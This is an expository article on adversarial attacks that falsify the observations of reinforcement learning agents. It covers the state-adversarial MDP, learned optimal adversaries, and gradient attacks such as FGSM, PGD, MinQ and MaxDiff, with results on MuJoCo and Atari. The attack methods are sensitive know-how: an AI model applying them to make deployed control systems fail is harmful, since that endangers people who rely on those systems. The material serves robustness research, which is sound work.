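# Reinforcement-learned attacks on what a reinforcement learning agent observes

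## The setting: a fixed agent, a true state and a falsified observation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Once trained, it still depends on its observations, the sensor readings or images it uses to choose its actions, and these can be wrong. Someone who chooses the errors carefully can make a good agent fail badly without changing the environment itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists false observations among the most studied ways of attacking such agents. Some of the most damaging attacks of this kind come from a second learner that earns reward whenever the agent loses reward.

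In the literature, the victim is the agent under attack. The adversary is the rule, often a neural network, that decides how to alter each observation.

### The decision problem and the victim

Researchers model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a car driving to a destination, the state might be the car's position, the actions might be steering commands, and the reward might be a small gain for progress and a large loss for hitting a wall. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

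A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state; a deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The return is the total reward of an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Two functions describe how good a policy is, and Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define them in the standard way. The value function is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards:

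V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The action-value function is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Training and the theory use discounted rewards, but the scores in tables of results are usually undiscounted sums of reward per episode.

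Two training algorithms produced most of the victims in these experiments. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced deep Q-learning, which trains a network called a deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes a state and estimates the action value of each available action. Training uses transitions drawn at random from a store of past experience. For each transition, it moves the estimate for (s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent sometimes tries a random action while it learns, and after training it takes the action with the highest estimate.

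Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adjusts the policy itself. It runs the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the value function predicted, and makes the better actions more likely. The objective does not reward moving an action's probability more than a set proportion, typically 20%, from its old value, so that one batch of experience cannot ruin the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without any limit.

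PPO handles continuous actions such as the torque on a joint, whereas DQN needs a finite list of actions to score. An attacker can use a DQN victim's own value estimates to tell how bad each action would be. The only values PPO learns are state values, V(s), so an attacker who wants action values for a PPO victim must get them some other way.

### One step of the attack

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the threat with a car that plans its route from GPS readings. Suppose the car is driving close to a wall on its right. The adversary sees the true position s and gives the policy a false position o, a metre further to the left. The policy steers right because there would be room to do so at o, but the car is actually at s, so it hits the wall.

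In symbols, at each time step t:

- the adversary sees the true state sₜ and chooses an observation oₜ from B(sₜ), the set of observations it may show in that state;
- the victim draws its action aₜ from π(· | oₜ);
- the environment pays R(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to a new state drawn from P(· | sₜ, aₜ).

The false observation affects only the victim's choice of action; the reward and the next state depend on the true state and on that action. Every loss therefore comes from the victim acting badly, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) stress in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. At the next step the adversary starts again from the new true state, so the GPS reading never strays further from the truth than B(s) allows, however long the attack lasts. B(s) does not limit how far the car itself goes off course, because each bad turn leaves it somewhere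 it would not have gone. The same order of moves appears in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), where the adversary's payoff is the negative of the victim's reward.

The victim's policy stays fixed throughout. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) defends this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

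Adversaries differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has the victim's network and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only watch the victim act. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) assumes a white-box attacker that does not know the environment's transition probabilities but can record states, actions and rewards. Russo and Proutiere use "white-box" differently, to mean that the attacker knows the dynamics and rewards as well as the policy.

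Gleave and colleagues doubt that an attacker could directly falsify an agent's observations in many settings. A pedestrian can step into a camera's view but cannot add noise to chosen pixels, and a trader can place orders but cannot rewrite the market data that another trader receives. Attackers do sometimes get into the sensors or the data stream, however, and *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) assumes that they have. Zhang and colleagues (2020) add that the adversary can represent the worst case of ordinary measurement error. This interpretation is pessimistic, because natural noise is not planned to make the agent fail.

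### The budget

If the adversary could report any position at all, the problem would be trivial. It could tell the car that it was in another town. The perturbation set B(s) prevents this, and most experiments define it with the maximum norm, also written ℓ∞:

B(s) = { o : |oᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

At every time step, the attacker may change all coordinates at once, each by up to the radius ε, called the budget, regardless of earlier changes. For a GPS reading with two coordinates, B(s) is a square with sides of length 2ε, centred on the car. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes this norm as the typical choice, and Venkatesh and colleagues used it in their continuous tasks in November 2026.

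Other norms allow different kinds of falsification. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared the maximum, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ norms on agents that play Atari games. The ℓ₂ norm limits the straight-line distance between the true and falsified observations, which would turn the car's square into a circle. The ℓ₁ norm limits the sum of all changes, so the attacker can concentrate the changes on a few pixels. In Pong, the ℓ₁ attack drew a fake ball below the real one. When the three limits were scaled to match, the ℓ₁ attacks did the most damage. The maximum norm prevents any single pixel from changing much, which keeps the alteration hard to see.

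What an adversary can do with a small budget also depends on the type of observation. A GPS reading that is one metre off describes a place where the car could be, so the policy may act correctly for that place and still crash. An imperceptible change to an image rarely depicts a different situation, and it works because the network misreads the image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treat these as separate weaknesses, one in the policy and one in the neural network. An agent that looks up its actions in a table instead of using a network can still fail if the adversary may report a neighbouring square of a grid. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, makes a similar distinction between superficial changes to an image and false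 information about the state.

### Threats that look similar

An attacker can also interfere with things other than the observation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the adversary act on any component of the decision process, from the observations to the transition probabilities. An attack on actions would turn the car's wheel a few degrees further than the policy specified, without altering the GPS reading. An attack on the transition probabilities would change the physics, for example by putting ice on the road or a heavy load in the boot. Research on "robust MDPs" studies such changes to the physics, and the agent still receives the true state, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Poisoning attacks tamper with rewards or data while the agent is still learning.

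False observations are most easily confused with the effects of an opponent that has its own body, such as another driver who swerves to confuse the car. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents like this for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial one won 86% by lying on the ground in contorted positions, without ever standing up. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of episodes against the same adversary, so the harm had come through what the runner observed. The runner's observations were still true, because they matched the blocker's actual position, which was part of the state of the game.

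Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this difference makes learning a defence harder when the agent retrains against a fixed falsifier of observations, because it can never be certain of the true state. If it retrains against a fixed opponent that acts in the environment, it still faces an ordinary MDP.

### The test environments

Most of the results come from two families of simulated tasks. The first runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. The body in the Hopper task has one leg, the one in Walker2d has two, and the one in Ant has four. HalfCheetah uses a two-dimensional runner with two legs. The observation is a list of numbers, mainly the positions and velocities of the body's parts, and the action sets the torques at the joints. Most of the reward is for moving forwards, so a victim that moves backwards can end with a negative return.

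| Task | Numbers in the observation | Budget ε | Natural return | Return under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 |

These are averages over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues kept the same budgets so that their attacks would be comparable. "Natural" means without any attack. The budgets apply to normalised observations, so 0.15 is not in metres or radians. The last column shows the return under uniform random noise within the budget, which is the baseline that a deliberate attack has to beat. Return falls by about a third on Hopper and Walker2d, but only about 7% on Ant.

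The second family is Atari video games, where the victim plays from the screen. Tretschk and colleagues describe the usual preprocessing. The game produces colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. The software merges four consecutive frames into one image, converts it to grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84. It then stacks the four most recent images, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. The input therefore has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, roughly 250 times as many as Ant's. The victim chooses among only six actions in Pong and at most 18 in any game. Papers in this field treat the stack as the state s, although the game's memory holds more than the screen shows. The victim's final score in a match of Pong ranges from −21, when it loses every point, to +21, when it wins every point.

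The budgets in Atari experiments are tiny. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The main Atari comparison by Sun and colleagues uses budgets from 0.0002 to 0.005, most of them below half a grey level. Huang and colleagues observed that their perturbations at ε = 0.001 disappear when the image is converted back to 8 bits. An attacker with such a budget must therefore alter the pixel values after the image reaches its final digital form and before they enter the network. These experiments are weak evidence about attackers who can only change what is on the screen or in front of the camera.

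### From gradient attacks to learned ones

Test-time attacks on trained agents began in February 2017, when Huang and colleagues adapted a method from image classification. They computed how the network's output responds to each pixel, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that made the victim's preferred action less likely. Across four Atari games and three training algorithms, ε = 0.001 in many cases cut the return by half or more. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) sort later refinements by whether the attacker acts at every step or only at chosen ones, and by whether it only turns the victim away from its best action or steers it towards a particular bad one.

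The first learned attackers date from 2018 and 2019. Tretschk and colleagues trained a network to produce the perturbations for DQN agents playing Pong, with its own goal of making the agents hit the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's line. In July 2019, Russo and Proutiere formulated the search for the most damaging attack as a Markov decision process and used reinforcement learning to train attackers on Pong and a few small control tasks.

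In 2020 Zhang and colleagues formalized the general setting as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), an ordinary MDP together with the perturbation set B(s). In a 2021 paper they trained a neural network with PPO to output the perturbation directly, and called this the "optimal" attack (their quotation marks). The name SA-RL comes from Sun and colleagues, who published a competing method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), later that year. PA-AD learns which way to push the victim's choice of action and uses gradients to find an observation that does so.

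## The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process

A false observation can reduce the victim's reward immediately, and it can also move the victim to a state where the next false observation will do more harm. An adversary that wants to do as much damage as possible therefore has to plan ahead. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) contrasts the early gradient attacks, which minimise the immediate reward, with an optimal attack, which should minimise the rewards of the whole trajectory.

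As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, this planning problem is an ordinary MDP with the adversary as the agent, the same form as the problem the victim learned to solve. Most later work builds on the derivation in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

### The state-adversarial decision process

An SA-MDP has six parts:

(S, A, B, R, P, γ)

All of them except B are part of any MDP, and B assigns a perturbation set B(s) to each true state s. Every observation is a member of S, so the victim always receives a possible true state. The 2020 paper also lets the reward depend on the next state, written R(s, a, s′), so the same steering action can earn a lower reward if the car hits a wall.

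The adversary is a function ν that takes the true state s and returns an observation ν(s) from B(s). Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is deterministic, depends only on the current state, and stays the same at every time step. These assumptions don't weaken an attacker facing a fixed, memoryless victim, as the derivation below shows.

A fixed victim and a fixed adversary together behave like a single policy. In state s, this combined policy takes action a with probability π(a | ν(s)). Its value therefore obeys the usual recursion:

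V_ν(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V_ν(s′) ]

The falsified observation enters only through π.

### The victim's value under the worst adversary

To find the lowest value that any adversary can force on the victim, replace ν(s) in this recursion with a minimum over everything in B(s). The result is a Bellman operator, a rule that takes one estimate V of the state values and returns a new one:

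(LV)(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

For each state and each permitted observation, L adds the expected reward to the discounted expected value of the next state, using the probabilities that the victim's policy π assigns to actions given that observation. It then takes the minimum over observations. The corresponding operator for an ordinary agent takes a maximum over the agent's actions, but here π already fixes the action probabilities.

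L is a contraction, which means it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor, here γ. To see why, take two estimates U and V, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state.

1. Pick a state s and a single observation o, and do the calculation inside the minimum once with U and once with V. Both versions use the same action probabilities, transitions and rewards, so the rewards cancel on subtraction. What remains is γ times an average of the gaps U(s′) − V(s′), and its size is at most γd.
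2. Let o* be the observation that gives the minimum for V. The minimum for U cannot be higher than the result of using o* with U, which exceeds the minimum for V by at most γd. Hence (LU)(s) ≤ (LV)(s) + γd.
3. The same argument with U and V exchanged gives (LV)(s) ≤ (LU)(s) + γd. The gap between LU and LV is therefore at most γd in every state.

Since γ is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one function V* satisfies LV* = V*, and that repeatedly applying L to any starting estimate converges to V*. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 applications of L when γ = 0.9, but can take as many as 459 when γ = 0.99.

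This fixed point is the victim's value under the optimal adversary. No adversary ν can push the victim's value lower, because the minimum over B(s) is never higher than the result of using ν(s). Applying L to V_ν therefore never raises it, and repeated applications converge to V*. An adversary that always shows the minimising observation achieves V*.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It starts with all values at zero, applies L to each state in turn, and stops when the largest change in a round falls below a threshold. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) still gives the same equation for a victim without memory.

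The proof requires γ < 1. At γ = 1 the gap need not shrink, and a victim that keeps losing reward forever has no finite value. Venkatesh and colleagues make the same point about ordinary Q-learning on a small grid task with γ = 1, where they stop every episode after 1,000 steps.

### The attacker's own decision process

The operator gives the victim's value under the worst attack. Lemma 1 of the 2020 paper formulates the same problem from the attacker's side as an MDP that any standard method can solve.

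| | Victim's process | Attacker's process |
|---|---|---|
| State | true state s | true state s |
| Action | action a | observation o |
| Next state | drawn from P(s′ \| s, a) | drawn from the average of P(s′ \| s, a) over the victim's possible actions |
| Reward | R(s, a, s′) | the negative of the victim's reward, or a large penalty if o is outside B(s) |
| Discount factor | γ | γ |

The attacker's transition probabilities are

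P̂(s′ | s, o) = Σₐ π(a | o) P(s′ | s, a)

In this process, the victim is part of the environment. The attacker reports a position, the victim's policy converts the report into a steering command, and the command and the road determine the vehicle's new position. The attacker can treat the last two steps as one random event.

The reward takes a more complicated form. For an observation inside B(s), it is

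R̂(s, o, s′) = − [ Σₐ π(a | o) P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) ] / [ Σₐ π(a | o) P(s′ | s, a) ]

In the attacker's process, the reward can depend only on s, o and s′, but the victim's reward also depends on its action a. Several actions may lead from s to the same s′, so the formula averages their rewards, weighting each action by the probability that the victim took it, given that s′ followed.

Suppose that on seeing o the car steers right with probability 0.8 and drives straight with probability 0.2. Steering right hits the wall half the time, for a reward of −10. Driving straight scrapes the wall one time in ten, for a reward of −5. The car therefore reaches the wall by steering right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and by driving straight with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The attacker's reward for a collision is then (0.40 × 10 + 0.02 × 5) / 0.42, or about 9.8, which is close to 10 because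 almost all collisions come from steering right.

The denominator equals P̂(s′ | s, o), so it cancels in the average over possible next states. This leaves −Σₐ π(a | o) R(s, a), the negative of the victim's expected reward. Russo and Proutiere had already used this shorter form in 2019. With either form, the attacker's value in each state is the negative of the victim's value under attack, so an attacker that maximises its own return minimises the victim's.

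Russo and Proutiere also showed that if the victim's policy π is deterministic, the value to the attacker of showing observation o in state s is −Q(s, π(o)), where Q is the victim's action-value function under the attack. Two observations that lead to the same action in a given state therefore have the same value. In Pong, an attacker that can see the victim's actions could learn the values of six actions instead of the values of all possible images, though it would still have to find an image that produces the action it wants.

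In Lemma 1 the attacker's action set is the whole of S, so something must stop it from reporting that the car is in another town. A penalty does this. Any observation outside B(s) earns the attacker a constant C, which is so low that no later gain can make up for it. Let m and M be the victim's lowest and highest possible rewards. An attacker that breaks the rule once receives C, and then at best −m at every later step. An attacker that keeps to the rule never receives less than −M per step. Breaking the rule is therefore never worthwhile if C lies below −M and also satisfies

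C < (γm − M) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any C below −100 is enough. Russo and Proutiere achieve the same effect by leaving the forbidden observations out of the attacker's action set.

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ < 1 has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so the attacker's problem always has an optimal adversary of this kind. Randomising cannot help the attacker, because the value of a random mixture of observations is the average of their values, which is never higher than the best of them. Memory cannot help either, because the victim's reaction and the next state depend only on the current state and observation, not on how the car reached its present position.

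The same adversary is also the worst possible one from every starting state, so the attacker does not need to know where an episode will begin. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues call the victim's return under this adversary an absolute lower bound, given the perturbation set.

### A three-state example

The appendix to the 2020 paper contains an environment small enough to solve by hand. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the victim where it is. "Move" takes it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The victim earns 1 for moving out of S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show any of the three states at any time. (The transitions printed in the appendix contradict its list of rewards. The version here produces the values that the appendix gives.)

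Without an attack, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, so each state has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Now let the adversary show S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3. A victim in S1 observes S2, so it stays and earns nothing at every step. A victim in S2 observes S1, so it moves to S3 and earns nothing. In S3 it observes S1 again and moves to the real S1, also for no reward. It never leaves S1, so the value of every state is 0.

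Applying the Bellman operator once confirms this. We start with an estimate of 0 for all three states. In each state, some permitted observation makes the victim choose the action with zero reward, so the minimum is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. The estimate has not changed, so it is the fixed point.

A victim that ignores its observations and picks each action by tossing a fair coin does better. In every state, one of the two actions gives a reward of 1, so the victim averages 0.5 per step and each state has a value of 50. The adversary cannot reduce this value, because the observations don't affect the victim's actions.

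| Policy | Value of S1, S2, S3 without attack | Value under the optimal adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a fair coin everywhere | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

For policies in between, suppose that with probability q, where q is at least one half, the victim takes the action that is rewarded in the state it sees. Its natural value is 100q in every state. Under attack, the adversary always shows a state in which the opposite action is rewarded, so the victim earns a reward only when it does not take the action that matches what it sees, and its value is 100(1 − q). Raising q increases the natural value by as much as it reduces the attacked value. At q = 0.9, the natural value is 90 and the attacked value is 10.

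The trade-off is this severe because B(s) contains every state, which means the victim's observation carries no reliable information. With smaller perturbation sets, a policy can react to large differences between states and still be hard to attack. Zhang and colleagues prove a general bound on the possible loss, which depends on how much the action probabilities vary within B(s). They also use the three-state example to show that an optimal memoryless defence does not always exist.

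### A failure without a neural network

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues showed that an agent can fail in a similar way even when the adversary has much less freedom. Their agent moves around a grid with one target and several traps. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while hitting a trap gives a reward of −1. The discount factor is 0.9. The researchers computed the agent's policy with policy iteration, an exact method that stores the best action for each cell in a table. Without an attack, the agent reaches the target easily.

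The adversary could shift the reported position by only one cell up, down, left or right. Solving the attacker's process from Lemma 1 produced an adversary that repeatedly made the agent run into a trap.

This agent looks up the reported cell correctly and takes the best action for that cell, but the action is harmful in the agent's actual cell, one cell away. The agent has no neural network that could misread its input, so the weakness is in the policy itself. A network that responded more smoothly to small input changes would not necessarily fix this, because neighbouring cells may require different actions. The agent needs a different policy, such as one that also uses past observations.

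The paper gives the agent's return under attack as minus infinity, which is true only of the undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.9, even an agent that lost 1 at every step forever would have a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10, and no attack could push it lower. The conclusion about the policy still holds, because the agent keeps hitting the trap with or without discounting.

Russo and Proutiere had published a similar example in 2019 and labelled its values undiscounted. Their agent had to reach one of two opposite corners of a 6 × 6 grid and lost 1 for every step. The adversary could again misreport the position by one cell. Under the optimal attack, the return was minus infinity from most starting cells, which means the agent never arrived.

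Both grids are small enough to solve exactly, so they show what an optimal adversary can do, with no doubt about whether training succeeded. But they cannot show how much of the damage to a large trained agent comes from its policy rather than its network.

### Attacks on states, actions and rewards

The reduction is not limited to observations. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to an attacker that can interfere at four moments in each time step:

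- before the victim observes anything, the attacker may change the true state, for example by pushing the car sideways;
- it may then change the observation;
- once the victim has chosen an action, it may substitute another;
- finally, it may change the reward that the victim receives.

At each step, the attacker can choose only from a set of permitted changes, just as B(s) limits changes to observations. Its goal can be any function of the state, the action and the victim's reward. An attack meant only to do damage uses the negative of the victim's reward. To make the victim imitate a target policy, the attacker can instead receive 1 whenever the victim's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise.

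McMahan and colleagues call the attacker's process a meta-MDP. It divides each time step into four decisions, and its state records what has happened since the time step began. At the first decision the state is only s. It then gains the observation, the action and the reward one by one, and after the fourth decision the attacker can forget them all. The attacker earns its reward only at the fourth decision. The discount factor per decision is the fourth root of γ, so that a full time step discounts by γ. Restricting the permitted set at one decision to the true value rules out that kind of attack. When only observation attacks are allowed, the meta-MDP gives the same optimal attacks as the process of Zhang and colleagues.

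Since this is again an MDP, it has an optimal attack that is deterministic and needs no memory beyond the current time step. McMahan and colleagues also prove that an attacker that knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute such an attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment, and that an attacker that does not know them can learn it from a polynomial number of samples. If the attacker can falsify rewards, the proof also requires the set of possible rewards to be finite.

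These guarantees rely on enumerating individual states and observations, and the usual test environments have far too many. Suppose the attacker could only raise each number in the observation by ε, lower it by ε, or leave it alone. Hopper, with 11 numbers, would allow 3¹¹ = 177,147 different observations in each state, and Ant, with 111 numbers, would allow about 10⁵³. An exact search is infeasible in such environments, so attackers have to train neural networks, which may not find the best attack.

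In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are products of short lists of features, and the difficulty of learning depends on the length of these lists rather than on the number of states. McMahan and colleagues show that if the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, so is the meta-MDP, with at most one feature more than the larger of the two. This is possible because the meta-MDP is divided into four decisions and uses the victim's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities at separate ones. In the process of Zhang and colleagues, a single transition multiplies the two, which makes it quadratic. The result does not cover the deep networks that play Atari games or control MuJoCo robots, because they are not linear in this sense.

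A small experiment compares the kinds of attack. A victim has 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid between opposite corners. It earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Without an attack, its return is 3. The attacker can act only in two unguarded regions of the grid. The optimal attack on observations lowers the return to −100, equivalent to five entries into lava, and the optimal attack on actions lowers it to −160. The attack on the true state keeps the victim from the goal but lowers the return only to 0.

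It makes sense that control of the actions did more damage than control of the observations. A false observation can only trigger an action that the victim's policy prescribes for some permitted observation. An attacker that can choose any action doesn't have this limit, so it can always do at least as much harm.

### What the reduction requires

The victim must not change during the attack. If it keeps learning, the transition probabilities in the attacker's process change too, and the best attack may change as well. The limits on the attacker must also apply to each time step separately. If the attacker could falsify only 50 observations per episode, for example, the state in the attacker's process would have to include how many it had left.

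To compute the optimal attack directly, the attacker needs the transition probabilities, the rewards and the victim's policy. Russo and Proutiere consider it more realistic that the attacker lacks this knowledge and learns by trial and error. It then tries false observations on the victim over many episodes, and needs to see only the true state and the reward at each step. Once trained, it no longer needs the reward but still needs the true state.

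Both requirements are easy to meet in a simulator but may not be elsewhere. A deployed robot might not transmit a reward signal, so an outside attacker might have to construct one from what is visible, such as the robot's speed. If the attacker sees only part of the true state, its problem is no longer an ordinary MDP, and an optimal memoryless attack is no longer guaranteed to exist.

The guarantee also fails if the victim has a memory. The victim may then react differently to the same observation depending on what it saw before, so the true state alone no longer determines the effect of a false observation. McMahan and colleagues make the problem a Markov decision process again by adding the contents of the victim's memory to the attacker's state. This works for any finite memory, but the process can become very large. On a grid of 25 cells, a victim that remembers its last three observations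 has 25³ = 15,625 possible memories. For victims with an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary an LSTM as well.

Venkatesh and colleagues measured what an attacker loses by ignoring the victim's memory. Their victim moves on a 5 × 5 grid and keeps a list of the cells where it could be, given its past observations and actions. It picks the action whose worst-case value across those cells is highest. Its average return was −159 under attackers that saw only the true cell, and −435 under attackers that also saw the list. A second victim, with the same decision rule but differently trained action values, averaged −352 and −611. Testing with only the first kind of attacker would have greatly overstated both victims' robustness.

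Even the better-informed attackers were far from optimal. They could have done more damage by always reporting the true cell, since the first victim's average return without any attack was −687. Its excessive caution often kept it wandering until the 1,000-step limit. The attackers may have fallen short partly because Venkatesh and colleagues trained each one against a single copy of the victim and then used it against 500 others. The reduction guarantees that an optimal adversary exists, but a trained one can perform much worse.

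## Why attacks that look one step ahead fall short

Most early attacks on trained agents did not plan ahead. At each time step, the attacker optimised a fixed score for the current observation, then started afresh at the next step. These one-step attacks need little or no training, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, still lists gradient attacks beside adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. One-step attacks differ in the score they optimise, but none of the usual scores is the victim's return under attack.

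### Making the best action less likely

The 2017 attack by Huang and colleagues minimises the probability of the best action, a⁺:

MinBest: min over o in B(s) of π(a⁺ | o)

The name comes from a later classification by Sun and colleagues, as do the names MaxWorst, MinQ and MaxDiff below. Huang and colleagues define a⁺ as the action the victim itself rates highest in the true state, which assumes that the victim is good at its task.

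To solve this with gradients, the attacker uses the loss J(o) = −log π(a⁺ | o), which rises as the probability falls. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats J as a linear function near s, so it moves every coordinate the full distance ε in the direction that raises J:

o = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

This takes one gradient computation per time step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower but usually more accurate. It takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the observation back into B(s) if a step takes it outside.

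Attacking a DQN victim requires an extra step because a tiny change to a pixel rarely alters which action the victim rates highest, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turn the victim's action values into probabilities when they compute the perturbation, but the victim still takes its top-rated action.

MinBest requires access to the victim's network, but not to rewards or knowledge of the environment. An attacker without the network can compute the perturbation on another policy trained for the same task and add it to the victim's observations. Huang and colleagues found that this did less damage but still lowered the return significantly in most games.

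### Steering towards bad actions

A less likely best action does not make the worst action more likely, as Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out. Suppose a car beside a wall should steer gently left. MinBest may only make it steer sharply left, which is almost as good. Their alternative maximises the probability of the action a⁻ that has the lowest value in the true state:

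MaxWorst: max over o in B(s) of π(a⁻ | o)

Pattanaik and colleagues call this attack optimal, but their proof concerns only the probability of one action at one time step. It does not show that the attack minimises the return.

Their algorithm uses the gradient only to choose a direction. It samples observations at several distances along that direction, checks which action the victim would take for each, and keeps the observation whose action has the lowest value in the true state. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this did more damage than the attack by Huang and colleagues. Trying random observations and keeping the worst, without using a gradient, also did more damage than that attack. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from checking the resulting action.

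MinQ takes all the actions into account, weighting the value of each by its probability:

MinQ: min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Q(s, a)

Sun and colleagues treat MinQ and MaxWorst as equivalent when the victim is deterministic. They are equivalent if some permitted observation triggers the worst action. If none does, every observation scores zero under MaxWorst, while MinQ still finds the worst of the actions the attacker can trigger.

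When actions are continuous, the attacker needs a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a) for any action. It follows the gradient of Q back through the critic and the policy, starting from o₀ = s:

oₖ₊₁ = oₖ − η · sign(∇ Q(s, π(oₖ)))

where η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to oₖ. The first argument of Q has to remain the true state, because that is where the victim will carry out the action. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that Pattanaik and colleagues had instead followed the gradient of Q(o, π(o)), which also falls when o merely depicts a bad situation. The corrected form worked better.

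PPO does not train such a critic, so Zhang and colleagues tried a substitute that minimises V(o), the value of the state that the victim observes. This has the same flaw, because the action that suits a bad situation may be harmless in the true one. On Walker2d, the victim's return was 4,589 under this critic attack, 4,480 under random noise and 4,620 without an attack.

### Learning the values separately

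Zhang and colleagues then trained a critic for the attack alone. Because the victim's policy is fixed, an attacker can run it, record the rewards, and learn its action values with Sarsa, a standard method that learns from each state, action, reward, next state and next action. Their Robust Sarsa (RS) attack trains the critic to minimise

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

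and then uses it for MinQ. The first sum makes the values consistent with the observed rewards. The second penalises the critic if its estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, because such jumps often reflect errors in the network and would send the gradient in a useless direction. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The penalty usually made the attack stronger. On Hopper, the victim's return under attack was 2,757 with an ordinary Sarsa critic and 779 with the robust one. On Walker2d, the returns were 2,225 and 914. But on Humanoid, a simulated human body, the attack did more damage with the ordinary critic, where the return was 716, than with the robust one, where it was 1,036.

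### Changing the behaviour as much as possible

The last of these attacks uses no values or rewards. Zhang and colleagues call it the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, and Sun and colleagues call it MaxDiff:

MaxDiff: max over o in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | o) )

D measures how much two probability distributions differ, and in practice it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a PPO victim that adds normally distributed noise to its actions, maximising D means moving the average action as far as possible, with more weight on dimensions that have less noise.

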